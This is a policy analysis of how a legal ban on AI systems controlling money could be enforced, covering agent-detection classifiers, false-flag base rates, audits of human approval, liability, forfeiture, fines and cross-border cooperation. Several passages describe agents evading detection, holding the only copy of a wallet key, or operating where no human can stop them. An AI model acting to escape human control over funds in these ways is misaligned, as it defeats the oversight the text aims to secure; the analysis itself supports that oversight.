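Investigators who cannot rely on owners to declare their agents have to look for signs of software, for example in activity on the bank's website. Wang and colleagues built a test site and recorded how seven AI agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum. The agents typed and scrolled differently from the students, and their pointers jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the screen.

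A classifier trained on these differences had an F1 score of 0.9994. F1 combines the share of cases a test catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it had not seen in training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details of the browser and computer raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this probably overstates how well the method works. The students used their own computers and the agents ran on a few test machines, so the classifier could have partly learned to recognise the machines. The researchers also designed it to tell known agents apart, not to identify new ones.

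Fayolle and colleagues used traces from the network connection and the browser to distinguish all six of their agents from humans. Attempts to conceal an agent often made it easier to recognise. Both studies describe the agents of early 2026, and Wang and colleagues expect the differences to shrink as agents become more humanlike. Neither method would detect an agent that pays through a software connection or a private key, since it never opens the bank's website. Both would also miss an AI system whose proposals are typed in by a clerk, because the clerk is the one using the website.

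Another method is to examine payment records. Marino and Juels urge researchers to improve the tools that exchanges and wallet companies could use to watch blockchains for patterns typical of agents. An early study, *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), had only 133 human and 137 bot addresses with known labels. Korolev (2026), in *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening*, describes a much larger commercial system, which scores each address by the amounts, timing and variety of its transactions and by its connections to other addresses. Korolev's company tested the system's score for "autonomous economic agents" on 10,007 known examples among 323 million Ethereum addresses. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

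| Share of all addresses flagged | Addresses flagged | Known agents caught | Known agents as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.23 million | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 323,000 | 78.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 32,300 | 28.8% | 8.9% |

Many of the remaining flags could be unlabelled agents rather than mistakes, and Korolev acknowledges that the share of false flags is unknown. The catch rates may be too high because the test included all the known examples, including those used in training. When the company simulated eight kinds of adversary, the system could not separate their activity from ordinary traffic.

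A more basic problem with using this system to enforce a ban is that it detects automation and cannot distinguish a payment chosen by a learned model from one chosen by a simple script. Its "agents" are mostly trading bots and programs that route orders between exchanges, many of which follow fixed rules and would therefore be allowed under the model clause. Investigators would have to find out another way whether a learned model chose the payment.

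The payments that AI agents make on x402 are no easier to classify. Ling and colleagues wanted to separate real purchases from fake ones, and found that most of the usual signs of manipulation were no longer useful, because identical amounts, regular timing and high volume are normal for an agent that pays a fixed price for data. Perfectly regular timing over a long period is still some evidence of a script, but an honest agent on a schedule would produce it too.

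These measurements come from public blockchains and test websites. Banks hold richer data, including names, devices and years of past behaviour, so they might do better, but outsiders cannot check their results.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a country has 100 million accounts, of which AI systems control 0.1% (100,000), and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would make 95,000 correct flags and 999,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

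A second check changes this a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from the first one's. Before any check, the odds that an account is AI-controlled are 1 to 999. This detector is 95 times as likely to flag an AI-controlled account as any other, so a flag multiplies the odds by 95. A flag from an equally accurate, independent check multiplies them by 95 again. But two checks that use similar evidence will often make the same mistake. For example, both might wrongly flag an account because a payroll script uses it to pay 400 people at midnight. The last row assumes that the second check also flags half of the accounts that the first one wrongly flagged.

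| | AI-controlled accounts | Other accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | |
| Flagged by one check | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 90,250 | 9,990 | 90% |
| Flagged by two checks with shared mistakes | 90,250 | 499,500 | 15% |

The second check has to be independent and take little staff time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,094,000 accounts that the first check flagged would take bank employees about 182,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. A bank could begin by asking the customer whether software uses the account.

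The proportion of correct flags also rises as agents become common. If AI systems controlled 5% of accounts, about 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct after one check. But many of those agents would be within the $100 and $1,000 limits, so a correct flag would not prove a breach. The law should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, not to freeze the account, because a freeze can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

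### Inspecting access rights, logs and approvals

None of the methods described so far can detect a company whose staff carry out an AI system's decisions. A bank's records look the same whether the staff weigh the system's advice or always follow it. An inspector has to go inside the firm to tell the difference.

The inspector can begin by listing every login, card and private key that can move the firm's money, and establishing who or what can use each one. If the AI system can propose payments but cannot make them, each payment requires a human action. The inspector can also ask a manager to demonstrate stopping a pending payment and switching off the system. A manager who has to call the software supplier first does not have the power that paragraph 8 requires.

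Logs show how the firm uses those rights. An inspector can compare the system's proposals with the firm's payments and check how often a reviewer changed or refused a proposal. Since a firm can alter its own logs, the inspector should compare them with the bank's record of when each instruction arrived. The inspector should also get the list of payments from the bank, because the firm could leave out payments it wants to hide.

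Inspectors can check a random sample of a firm's payments instead of all of them. Suppose that 1% of the payments had no real approval. The chance that a random sample of *n* payments contains none of these is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 299 payments this is just under 5%, so a sample of that size gives a 95% chance of finding at least one payment without approval. The required sample is almost the same size for a firm that makes 100,000 payments a year and one that makes 100 million. Rarer breaches require a much larger sample, rising to 2,995 payments if only 0.1% lacked approval.

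The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every unapproved payment in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the sample has to grow to 598. Finding one unapproved payment also proves only one lapse, which may have been accidental. No known published study has measured how often inspectors judge such approvals correctly, so this method has no measured error rate to compare with those of the detectors.

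### When approval is only nominal

A simpler calculation can show that real approval was impossible. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read each one. Reading them all takes about 83 hours a day, which requires 11 people working eight hours each. If the firm employs two, they have less than six seconds for each payment even if they never take a break, which is strong evidence that their approval is nominal.

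The firm might have a good explanation, such as that most of the payments follow fixed rules and need no approval, or that the reviewers approve lists of similar payments, which they can read faster. The inspector should therefore count only the payments that the AI system chose, and time the reviewers on a typical list instead of assuming 30 seconds.

Something similar has happened in health insurance. ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported in 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna had picked out claims and doctors had then signed off more than 300,000 refusals of payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

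Hiring nine more reviewers would not necessarily solve the problem, because people often go along with software even when they have time to disagree with it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

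Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

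People do not always defer to algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. A reviewer who regularly catches errors may therefore stay alert. Reviewers are more likely to stop checking a system that is right for months at a time, which is also the kind a firm is most likely to trust with its money. None of these experiments tested payment clerks, so they suggest that clerks could defer too readily but don't show how often that would happen.

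An inspector can measure how often a firm's reviewers catch errors by planting false proposals, such as an invoice from a supplier that does not exist, and blocking any that the reviewers approve. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray display. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would have less than one chance in 1,000 of missing ten planted invoices in a row. The results are better evidence than a low refusal rate, which may simply mean that the system rarely makes a bad proposal.

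A rule based on these tests could follow the duties on gatekeepers:

> A company that relies on human approval under paragraph 3 must record what the AI system proposed, who approved it, what that person saw and how long they took. The firm that makes the payment must keep its own record of when the approval arrived. An inspector may check payments at random and plant false proposals. If the reviewers had too little time to read what they approved, or approved most of the false proposals, the law presumes the payments had no human approval unless the company proves otherwise. No firm may freeze an account only because software has flagged it.

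The presumption matters because the company has the records and the inspector does not. In the United States it could support a civil penalty, but in a criminal case the prosecution must prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

Compliance would be much easier to check in companies than among individuals. Few legislatures would let inspectors search homes to find out whether a person or an AI system chose a $200 purchase, and an owner who runs an agent on a home computer has no staff to count and no logs kept by anyone else. But a company could pass every test with reviewers who read each proposal carefully, catch the false ones and otherwise agree. The AI system would still choose most of what the company did with its money, which paragraph 3 allows because a human could stop it.

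## Setting penalties and dealing with funds no human controls

Once an inspector finds payments that nobody really approved, the state has to identify a responsible person or company, stop the money from moving, decide who gets it and punish the breach. If the money might disappear, a court can freeze it before anyone identifies who is responsible.

### Who answers for a breach

Suppose an AI agent spends $40,000 of an importer's money without approval. A software company (the deployer) set up and runs the agent, a laboratory developed the model, and the importer's parent company takes the profits. A statute could hold the importer, the deployer, the laboratory or the parent company responsible.

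| Who answers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the importer) | Can cancel the agent's access | May be missing, poor or a shell company |
| Deployer (the software company) | Can set limits and stop the agent | May not know who approves payments |
| Developer (the laboratory) | Usually has money, and can correct a defect for every user | Cannot see or stop a model that others have downloaded |
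| Whoever benefits (the parent company) | A nominee cannot shield the real owner | Profits are hard to trace, and an agent may keep what it earns |

Missouri House Bill 1769 combines these rules for harm caused by AI. The owner or user who directed the system is responsible, while the developer is liable for defects or negligence. A court may hold a parent company liable if it deliberately gave a subsidiary too little capital or used layers of companies to hide its control. Owners cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the AI system or pointing out that someone labelled it "aligned".

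A breach of the ban may harm nobody, so the rule needs changes. The owner should be liable for every breach, because the owner let the agent have the money. The deployer should be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the payments were illegal, and the developer should be liable if a defect caused them. An innocent beneficiary should return the profit but pay no fine. Anyone who gives up the last human power to stop an agent should remain liable for its later payments. Otherwise, a founder could escape liability by resigning from a company that an AI system runs.

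### How a court sued Ooki DAO

A court also has to notify the defendant, which is difficult if the defendant has no address or officers. Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, first ran the platform through an LLC, then handed it to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, believed they did this to avoid legal accountability.

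In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders and sued the DAO. It delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. The Northern District of California (2022), a federal trial court, accepted this as proper service. Four outside groups objected. At a hearing, Judge William Orrick learned that the CFTC knew of two token holders in the United States, the founders. The Northern District of California's *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022) required the CFTC to serve them too. The judge then ruled that the DAO had received "both actual notice and the best notice practicable", as Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) reports.

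The DAO's liability depended on whether it was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, which counts associations as persons. California law defines an unincorporated association as two or more persons who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, according to the National Law Review. The judge found that the token holders met this definition.

Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the cryptocurrency investment firm Grayscale, suggested in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that people stayed away because appearing might have meant admitting membership, and with it personal liability. In June 2023 the court therefore entered a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win when the defendant does not respond. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. The Northern District of California's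 *Judgment* (2023) also banned the DAO from trading and ordered US web hosts and domain-name companies to take its website down once they had notice. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) notes that involving these companies may have been the only way to give the court's order any effect.

In its separate settlement, the CFTC also found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations (CFTC, 2023).

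The judgment is limited as a precedent because nobody argued the other side. It also depended on the organisation having human members. If AI agents held all the tokens, there might be no "persons" to form an association. A ban should therefore let courts proceed against the assets of an organisation that has no members, and let notice be given through its website or blockchain address. In *LCX v. Doe* (2022), a New York court allowed legal papers to be served by sending a token to a wallet.

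### Freezing money and taking it

A freeze stops money from moving while a court decides a case, and forfeiture transfers title to the state. A bank can carry out both on a deposit by blocking the account, which makes the agent's login useless, and later paying the balance to the state.

A stablecoin issuer can do much the same by adding the agent's address to a list in the token's smart contract. The contract then rejects transfers from that address, even if the agent signs them with its private key. If the court orders forfeiture, the issuer can destroy the frozen tokens and create the same number at an address the state controls. The court should issue the freezing order without warning the owner, because an agent could swap its stablecoins for ether within minutes.

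No company can freeze ether or bitcoin in self-custody. Marino and Juels note that Ethereum has rolled back its ledger at least once, but that required agreement across the network, which one country's court cannot compel. The state therefore needs the private key to seize the funds. In 2022, US investigators recovered about 94,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex after decrypting a file of keys in a suspect's online storage.

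If an agent on a rented server has the only copy of a wallet's key, the cloud host should copy the server's storage before shutting it down. Shutting it down first could destroy the key and leave the money out of everyone's reach, including the victims'. Copying might fail, because some agents run on secure hardware that hides its contents even from the host. The state could then win title to the tokens without gaining custody of them. The court order would still have some use, since exchanges could refuse tokens from that address or hand them over to the state.

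### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash, a mixing service made of smart contracts on Ethereum, shows what happens when a government tries to block the program rather than the money. A user might deposit 100 ether in a pool with other people's deposits of the same size, receive a secret password, and later use the password to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. With enough users, outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits.

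Tornado Cash's developers could at first change its pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power by making at least 20 contracts permanently unchangeable, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. North Korea's Lazarus Group later used the service to launder stolen cryptocurrency, and in August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office prohibited dealings with Tornado Cash, including the unchangeable contracts.

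Six users sued, including one who had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. A trial court sided with the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner can normally exclude other people. Nobody could change the pool contracts, remove them or stop anyone from using them, so the court held that they were not property.

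The Treasury cited its own definition of property, which includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and services. The court replied that people can own those too, and that the software was neither a contract nor a service. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts, as an inventor profits from a patent. The court found that those fees came from a separate, changeable contract. It added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. It left it to Congress to update the law.

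The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Roman Storm, one of the developers, has cited that decision in his defence, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that a jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges, while Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. He says he is being prosecuted for writing code and for a protocol he does not control.

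*Van Loon* does not protect an agent's money from forfeiture, because a person can own tokens even if nobody can own the program that moves them. Its reasoning may not protect every program either, since BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their services and that the government might still be able to sanction those. Developers who can still change their program could therefore be exposed to sanctions, as Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns, while those who give up that ability are not.

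A ban should not reward people for giving up control. Paragraph 6 of the model clause avoids this by punishing anyone who lets an AI system control money that no human can take back. Officials could identify the people who took part in that decision, even if they could do nothing about the program afterwards. The paragraph would not cover Tornado Cash, which follows fixed rules, but it would cover someone who put a learned model in charge of money that no human could take back.

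### Who gets the money

Civil forfeiture is useful against money that no human controls because US law allows a case against the property itself. A court can decide who gets an agent's money even if nobody knows who owns it, and if no one claims it after public notice, the state usually wins by default. But forfeiture can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let a state take a car that a woman owned jointly with her husband, who had used it without her knowledge to meet a prostitute. Many forfeiture statutes now protect innocent owners, and a ban should too. Victims of theft or fraud should have the first claim and innocent owners the second, with the state taking only what remains.

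Lawmakers must also decide what happens to money the agent has already spent. Missouri's bill leaves this open. Suppose the importer's agent spent the $40,000 on computers. The seller had paid $34,000 for them and did not know the buyer was software. By the time anyone discovers the breach, the used computers are worth $25,000.

| | Payment valid | Payment void |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Keeps $40,000, a profit of $6,000 | Refunds $40,000 and gets the computers back, a loss of $9,000 |
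| Importer | Keeps computers worth $25,000 | Gets its $40,000 back |

The void rule hurts the innocent seller and helps the importer, which broke the law. The importer could also report its own breach to cancel any purchase it regretted. If the agent had bought computing time, there would be nothing to return, and the seller could lose the full cost of providing it unless the court made the importer pay for the time used.

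The void rule could give sellers a reason to ask for proof of human approval. That might be reasonable for a $40,000 order, but few sellers could check thousands of small ones. A better rule would leave the payment valid unless the recipient knew about the breach or gave nothing in return. US securities law offers a precedent. Contracts made in violation of its rules are void, but in *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970) the Supreme Court read this to mean that the guilty party cannot enforce them, while an innocent one may still have rights.

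Declaring a blockchain payment void doesn't return the tokens. A court would have to order the recipient to send them back, and could not do so if the recipient was unknown.

### How large a fine has to be

If most payments stay valid, the ban depends on penalties to deter owners. Suppose a breach earns a firm $1 million and the state catches 8% of breaches, though nobody has measured the real figure. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average result, will break the law if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. To deter this firm, the fine plus any profit the state takes back must exceed $12.5 million ($1 million ÷ 0.08). If the total were $5 million, the firm would lose $400,000 on average and still come out $600,000 ahead.

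| Share of breaches caught | Fine needed to deter a $1 million breach |
|---|---|
| 2% | More than $50 million |
| 8% | More than $12.5 million |
| 20% | More than $5 million |
| 50% | More than $2 million |

By the same calculation, a fine the size of Ooki DAO's would deter only breaches that earned less than about $51,000. A cautious firm might obey the law at a lower fine, but a firm that expected to avoid detection would need a higher one.

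Very large fines may also be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government take $357,144 from a man who had failed to declare it when leaving the country, because the loss was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A fine based on a multiple of the gain would be easier to defend than a large fixed sum, since it would be small for an owner whose agent had overspent by $50.

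Many individuals could not pay such a fine. If someone with $200,000 earns $1 million from a breach, the most they can lose is $1.2 million, even if the state recovers all the profit. The state would have to catch more than 83% of breaches to deter them with money alone. If the profit is in a wallet that the state cannot open, no fine is large enough to deter them. The same is true of a company with no assets.

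### Licences, personal liability and disclosure

Losing a licence can cost a firm more than it has in cash. If a trading firm earns $3 million a year from licensed business, a five-year ban costs it $15 million. An 8% chance of that ban is an expected loss of $1.2 million, which is enough to deter the $1 million breach. The threat works only on firms that have a licence and want to keep it.

A fine on a company may not deter the manager who breaks the law. The manager might earn a $100,000 bonus from the breach while shareholders pay the $12.5 million fine. Personal liability would give that manager a reason to obey, through a personal fine, a ban on managing companies or, for deliberate breaches, prison. Prison can also punish people with no assets, but a legislature should reserve it for those who knowingly remove human control or lie to investigators, so that no one goes to prison for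 misunderstanding an app's settings.

Raising the chance of detection is often better than raising the penalty. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, so it may not apply fully to companies.

Voluntary disclosure can raise that chance at little expense, because owners know about breaches that investigators cannot see. The discount for disclosing has to be large enough that disclosure costs the firm no more than silence. With a $12.5 million fine and an 8% chance of detection, silence costs the firm $1 million on average. Disclosure costs the same if the firm only has to return its $1 million profit, so even a small additional penalty would make silence cheaper. If the fine were $20 million, silence would cost $1.6 million on average, and the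 state could charge a firm that disclosed up to $600,000 on top of the profit. The discount should end once the firm learns of an investigation, because otherwise firms would wait to see whether they were being investigated before disclosing.

Disclosure works especially well for accidents, such as when a software error causes an agent to exceed its limit. Missouri's bill would require owners and developers to report serious injuries, deaths and major property damage. A similar duty to report breaches of the ban would work better for companies than for individuals, who have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

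These rules could follow the duties on approval:

The owner of the money is liable for a breach. The deployer is also liable if it knew or should have known, and the developer if a defect caused the breach. Anyone who gives up the last human power to stop an AI system is liable for its later payments. Anyone who profits must return the profit. A payment stays valid unless the recipient knew of the breach or gave nothing in return. The owner cannot cancel it. A court may freeze money before it identifies the owner, and may order a host to copy a server before shutting it down. Victims have the first claim on forfeited money and innocent owners the second. The fine for a deliberate breach is up to 20 times the gain, and a court may also remove a licence or ban a manager. An owner who reports a breach before learning of an investigation returns the gain and pays a fine of no more than half that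 amount.

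## Enforcing the ban across borders

Fines, forfeiture and bans on managers work only against people and property that a court can reach. If an owner lives abroad and their agent holds its own private key, the court may be unable to reach either the owner or the property.

### One payment through four countries

Suppose Bruno lives in a country that allows AI-run companies. He runs an agent on a rented server in a second country and gives it the only copy of the key to a wallet with $500,000 in USDC, which is issued by the American company Circle. Every month the agent pays $20,000 to a workshop in a country that has adopted the model clause. The workshop ships metal parts to Bruno and sells the USDC through a local exchange.

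A country may often apply its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, but it may not send its police into another country without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice explained in the *Lotus* case (1927). The country with the ban can therefore declare Bruno an offender but cannot arrest him unless he travels there or another country hands him over.

| Step | Who has jurisdiction | What they can reach |
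|---|---|---|
| Bruno gives the agent the key | His own country, and the country with the ban if its law covers conduct abroad | Bruno, but he has broken no law at home |
| The agent runs on a server | The server's country | The server and perhaps a copy of the key |
| The agent holds USDC | The United States, through Circle | The tokens, which Circle can freeze |
| The agent pays the workshop | The country with the ban | The workshop, its records and the next shipment |
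| The workshop sells the USDC | The country with the ban | The exchange, the $20,000 and whatever the workshop said about the payer |

The country with the ban has full power only over the workshop and the exchange, which have probably done nothing wrong. The model clause forbids people to let an AI system control money, and the workshop merely accepted a payment. The statute should also state that it applies abroad, because courts may assume that it does not. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court refused to apply a securities fraud law to shares bought on a foreign exchange because Congress had not clearly extended it that far. A drafter could add:

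> This law applies to a person abroad whose AI system pays anyone in this country. The regulator may publish the names and addresses of payers who break this law. Starting seven days after publication, no business here may knowingly supply those payers or accept their payments.

The agent can create a new blockchain address in seconds, so a list of its addresses would soon be out of date. Bruno's name and delivery address are harder to change, because the workshop has to ship the parts somewhere.

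Fining Bruno would achieve little while he stays in his home country, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penal laws. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in *The Antelope* (1825). A victim who wins compensation has a better chance of collecting it abroad, which is a reason to let both victims and the state sue.

### Asking another country for help

Mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence or seize property, is the weakest tool. An investigator sends the request through a central office at home to its counterpart abroad, which checks it and asks a local court for an order. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

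Besides delay, investigators face the problem of dual criminality. Many countries will seize property for a foreign investigator only if the conduct would be a crime in both places. Bruno's country allows what he did, so it would probably refuse. The server's country might refuse too, and so might the United States, which has no such ban. Investigators would have a better chance of getting help if they could also show fraud or tax evasion.

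Recovering cryptocurrency is hard even when most governments agree that someone stole it. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the main international body against money laundering, describes how they moved it through mixing services, links between blockchains and more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks* reports that 3.8% of it, about $55 million, had been recovered by mid-2025. Bruno is less capable than North Korea, but investigators would also spend far less effort on a workshop's invoices.

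Cooperation works better against people who use ordinary companies and bank accounts. In June 2025 Spanish police, with help from Estonia, France, the United States and Europol, broke up a network that had allegedly laundered €460 million from more than 5,000 victims of investment fraud. Regulators and financial intelligence units, the offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious payments, can also exchange information directly. This is quicker than a formal request, but it usually gives investigators leads rather than the power to seize money.

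### The Financial Action Task Force and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can put pressure on a whole country. It publishes 40 recommendations on money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well those laws work. A country with serious weaknesses may have to agree to a plan of reforms and go on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. FATF also keeps a blacklist, which includes Iran and North Korea, and asks its members to take measures against the countries on it.

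Grey-listing hurts a country because banks and investors treat it as riskier, even though there is no fine. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of national output on average. For a country with an output of $100 billion a year, that would be $7.6 billion, more than three times what Delaware earns from company fees and taxes. In a 2016 paper, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in data from the payment network SWIFT. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before.

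These averages are uncertain because countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors. The effect also varies widely between countries. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet foreign direct investment there rose to about $31 billion in 2023. The threat is therefore likely to work better on a small, poor country than on a rich financial centre.

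The FATF cannot currently list a country for letting AI systems control money, because none of its recommendations forbids that. Members would have to change the recommendations by consensus, and both Argentina and the United States are members. The FATF did extend its rules to cryptocurrency, which it calls virtual assets, in October 2018, and it added detailed requirements in June 2019. As of April 2026, of 149 jurisdictions reviewed, one complied fully, 51 complied largely, 64 complied partially and 33 did not comply (FATF, 2026). About 35% had therefore reached an acceptable standard nearly seven years after the FATF added the detailed requirements.

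Countries that prohibit cryptocurrency firms are the closest comparison in these figures to a ban on AI systems controlling money. In the FATF's 2026 survey, 33 of 144 respondents had a full or partial prohibition, compared with 16 of 151 in 2023. Reviewers had rated 22 of the 33 and found only six largely compliant. Of the 21 with a full prohibition, 16 said they had acted against illegal firms, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier. The same document's summary nevertheless says that countries with prohibitions have made no progress on enforcement. The survey answers are unverified, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

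### Names that travel with a transfer

Under the FATF's "travel rule", each time an exchange or similar firm sends cryptocurrency to another, it must pass on the sender's and recipient's names, their account or wallet details, and further information that identifies the sender. The receiving firm can then check both names against sanctions lists.

In the FATF's survey, 91 of 109 respondents (83%) had passed travel rule laws, up from 85 of 117 (73%) the year before. The percentage rose partly because there were fewer respondents. The 91 are fewer than half of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network, although those with a full prohibition do not need the rule. Of the 91, 55 had not yet issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action to enforce it. Argentina had no travel rule law in the survey.

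The required information identifies the customer but not who chose the payment. If Bruno kept his agent's money at an exchange, the message would name Bruno even when the agent chose the payment. Countries could agree to add one field to mark payments chosen by an AI system and another to name the human who can stop it. Honest owners would fill in both fields, and prosecutors could use false entries as evidence against dishonest owners.

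But Bruno's agent pays from its own wallet, so there is no sending firm. The workshop's exchange should still ask the workshop who sent the money. The workshop will give the name on the invoice, which may belong to a nominee or an AI-run company.

### Cutting off banks and sanctioning foreign firms

A bank that cannot settle dollar payments itself keeps a correspondent account with a bank that can, usually in New York. If it loses that account, it may be unable to pay for its customers' imports. Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can order US banks to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts if it finds the bank to be a serious money laundering concern. In February 2018 the Treasury merely proposed doing this to ABLV, a large Latvian bank. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail.

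A country with a major currency could threaten the same measure against banks that give AI systems unlimited access to accounts. The United States would need a new statute, because section 311 covers money laundering, not AI. The measure is also indiscriminate, as ordinary depositors lost access to their bank when ABLV closed. The measure would not directly affect Bruno's agent, which has no bank account, but it could make his government reconsider whether companies like his are worth having.

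Sanctions on third-country firms reach furthest. A government threatens to cut foreign companies off from its market if they deal with a particular party. The European Union forbids its companies to obey certain US sanctions on Iran, yet the French oil company Total left Iran in 2018 because it could not risk its business with US banks and investors. A cloud host or exchange that served Bruno's agent might likewise stop, to protect its business in the sanctioning country.

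Cryptocurrency firms have been harder to isolate. The United States sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, but it kept trading until March 2025, when police in several countries seized its servers and website. The US Treasury later reported that Garantex's employees had set up a replacement called Grinex and moved customers' funds there.

Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, according to FATF. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione adapted by launching its own dollar stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze. The Treasury cut Huione off from US banks in October 2025.

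Both companies served people whom most governments regard as criminals. Imposing sanctions on a business that is legal in its own country would be more hostile, and that country might retaliate. A government is unlikely to take that step because of a few agents that buy metal parts.

### Wallets and exchanges outside supervision

The FATF's standards mainly bind firms, and the FATF acknowledges that transfers between two self-custody wallets, where no firm takes part, are generally outside its controls. Nobody knows how large these transfers are, because estimates from blockchain analysis companies differ widely. In the survey, 58 of the 66 countries that rated the risk called it high, but only 31 of 133 collected data on it.

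Decentralised exchanges, which use smart contracts to swap one token for another, widen the enforcement gap. The FATF's rules cover people who control such an exchange, even if they call it decentralised, but do not apply if nobody controls it. Of 142 countries, 132 had not identified any exchange in their territory that the rules covered. Two countries had licensed such an exchange, and one had taken enforcement action.

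Before any court ordered a freeze, Bruno's agent could therefore swap its USDC for ether or for DAI, a stablecoin with no freeze function. FATF reports that freezes of Tether's tokens in mid-2025 may push sanctioned Iranian users towards DAI. Bridges between blockchains can also issue copies of a stablecoin that the original issuer cannot directly freeze.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can spend its tokens without selling them for ordinary money. North Korea's arms-trading organisation has used Tether's USDT in deals for military equipment and copper, so some sellers will accept it, but the FATF has little data on how common such purchases are. The workshop will probably need an exchange or a bank to pay wages and taxes. If it can pay its suppliers in ether and they can do the same, the country with the ban loses its last chance to detect the money.

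Countries could narrow the gap by requiring stablecoin issuers to let only approved addresses hold their tokens, instead of blocking addresses one by one. A financial institution in Switzerland plans to issue a Swiss franc stablecoin this way, with banks identifying the person behind each wallet, including self-custody wallets. Such a rule would keep an anonymous agent from receiving the token, although a human could still lend an approved wallet to an agent. It would also exclude people with legitimate reasons for privacy, and FATF warns that these users might switch to other tokens.

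### What an international agreement would need

A treaty would remove the problem of dual criminality, because every member would have to make the same conduct illegal. It would need at least five parts:

1. **A shared definition.** If one member counts only language models as AI and another counts any learned model, a trading firm will move to the narrower one. Members would find it easiest to agree on money that no human can take back, as in paragraph 6 of the model clause.
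2. **A duty not to register certain companies.** Members would refuse to register AI-run companies, or at least those without a human who can stop every payment. Existing companies would need time to appoint one.
3. **Reporting.** Members would share the names and addresses of known offenders within hours. They would also publish yearly counts of licences, breaches and frozen funds.
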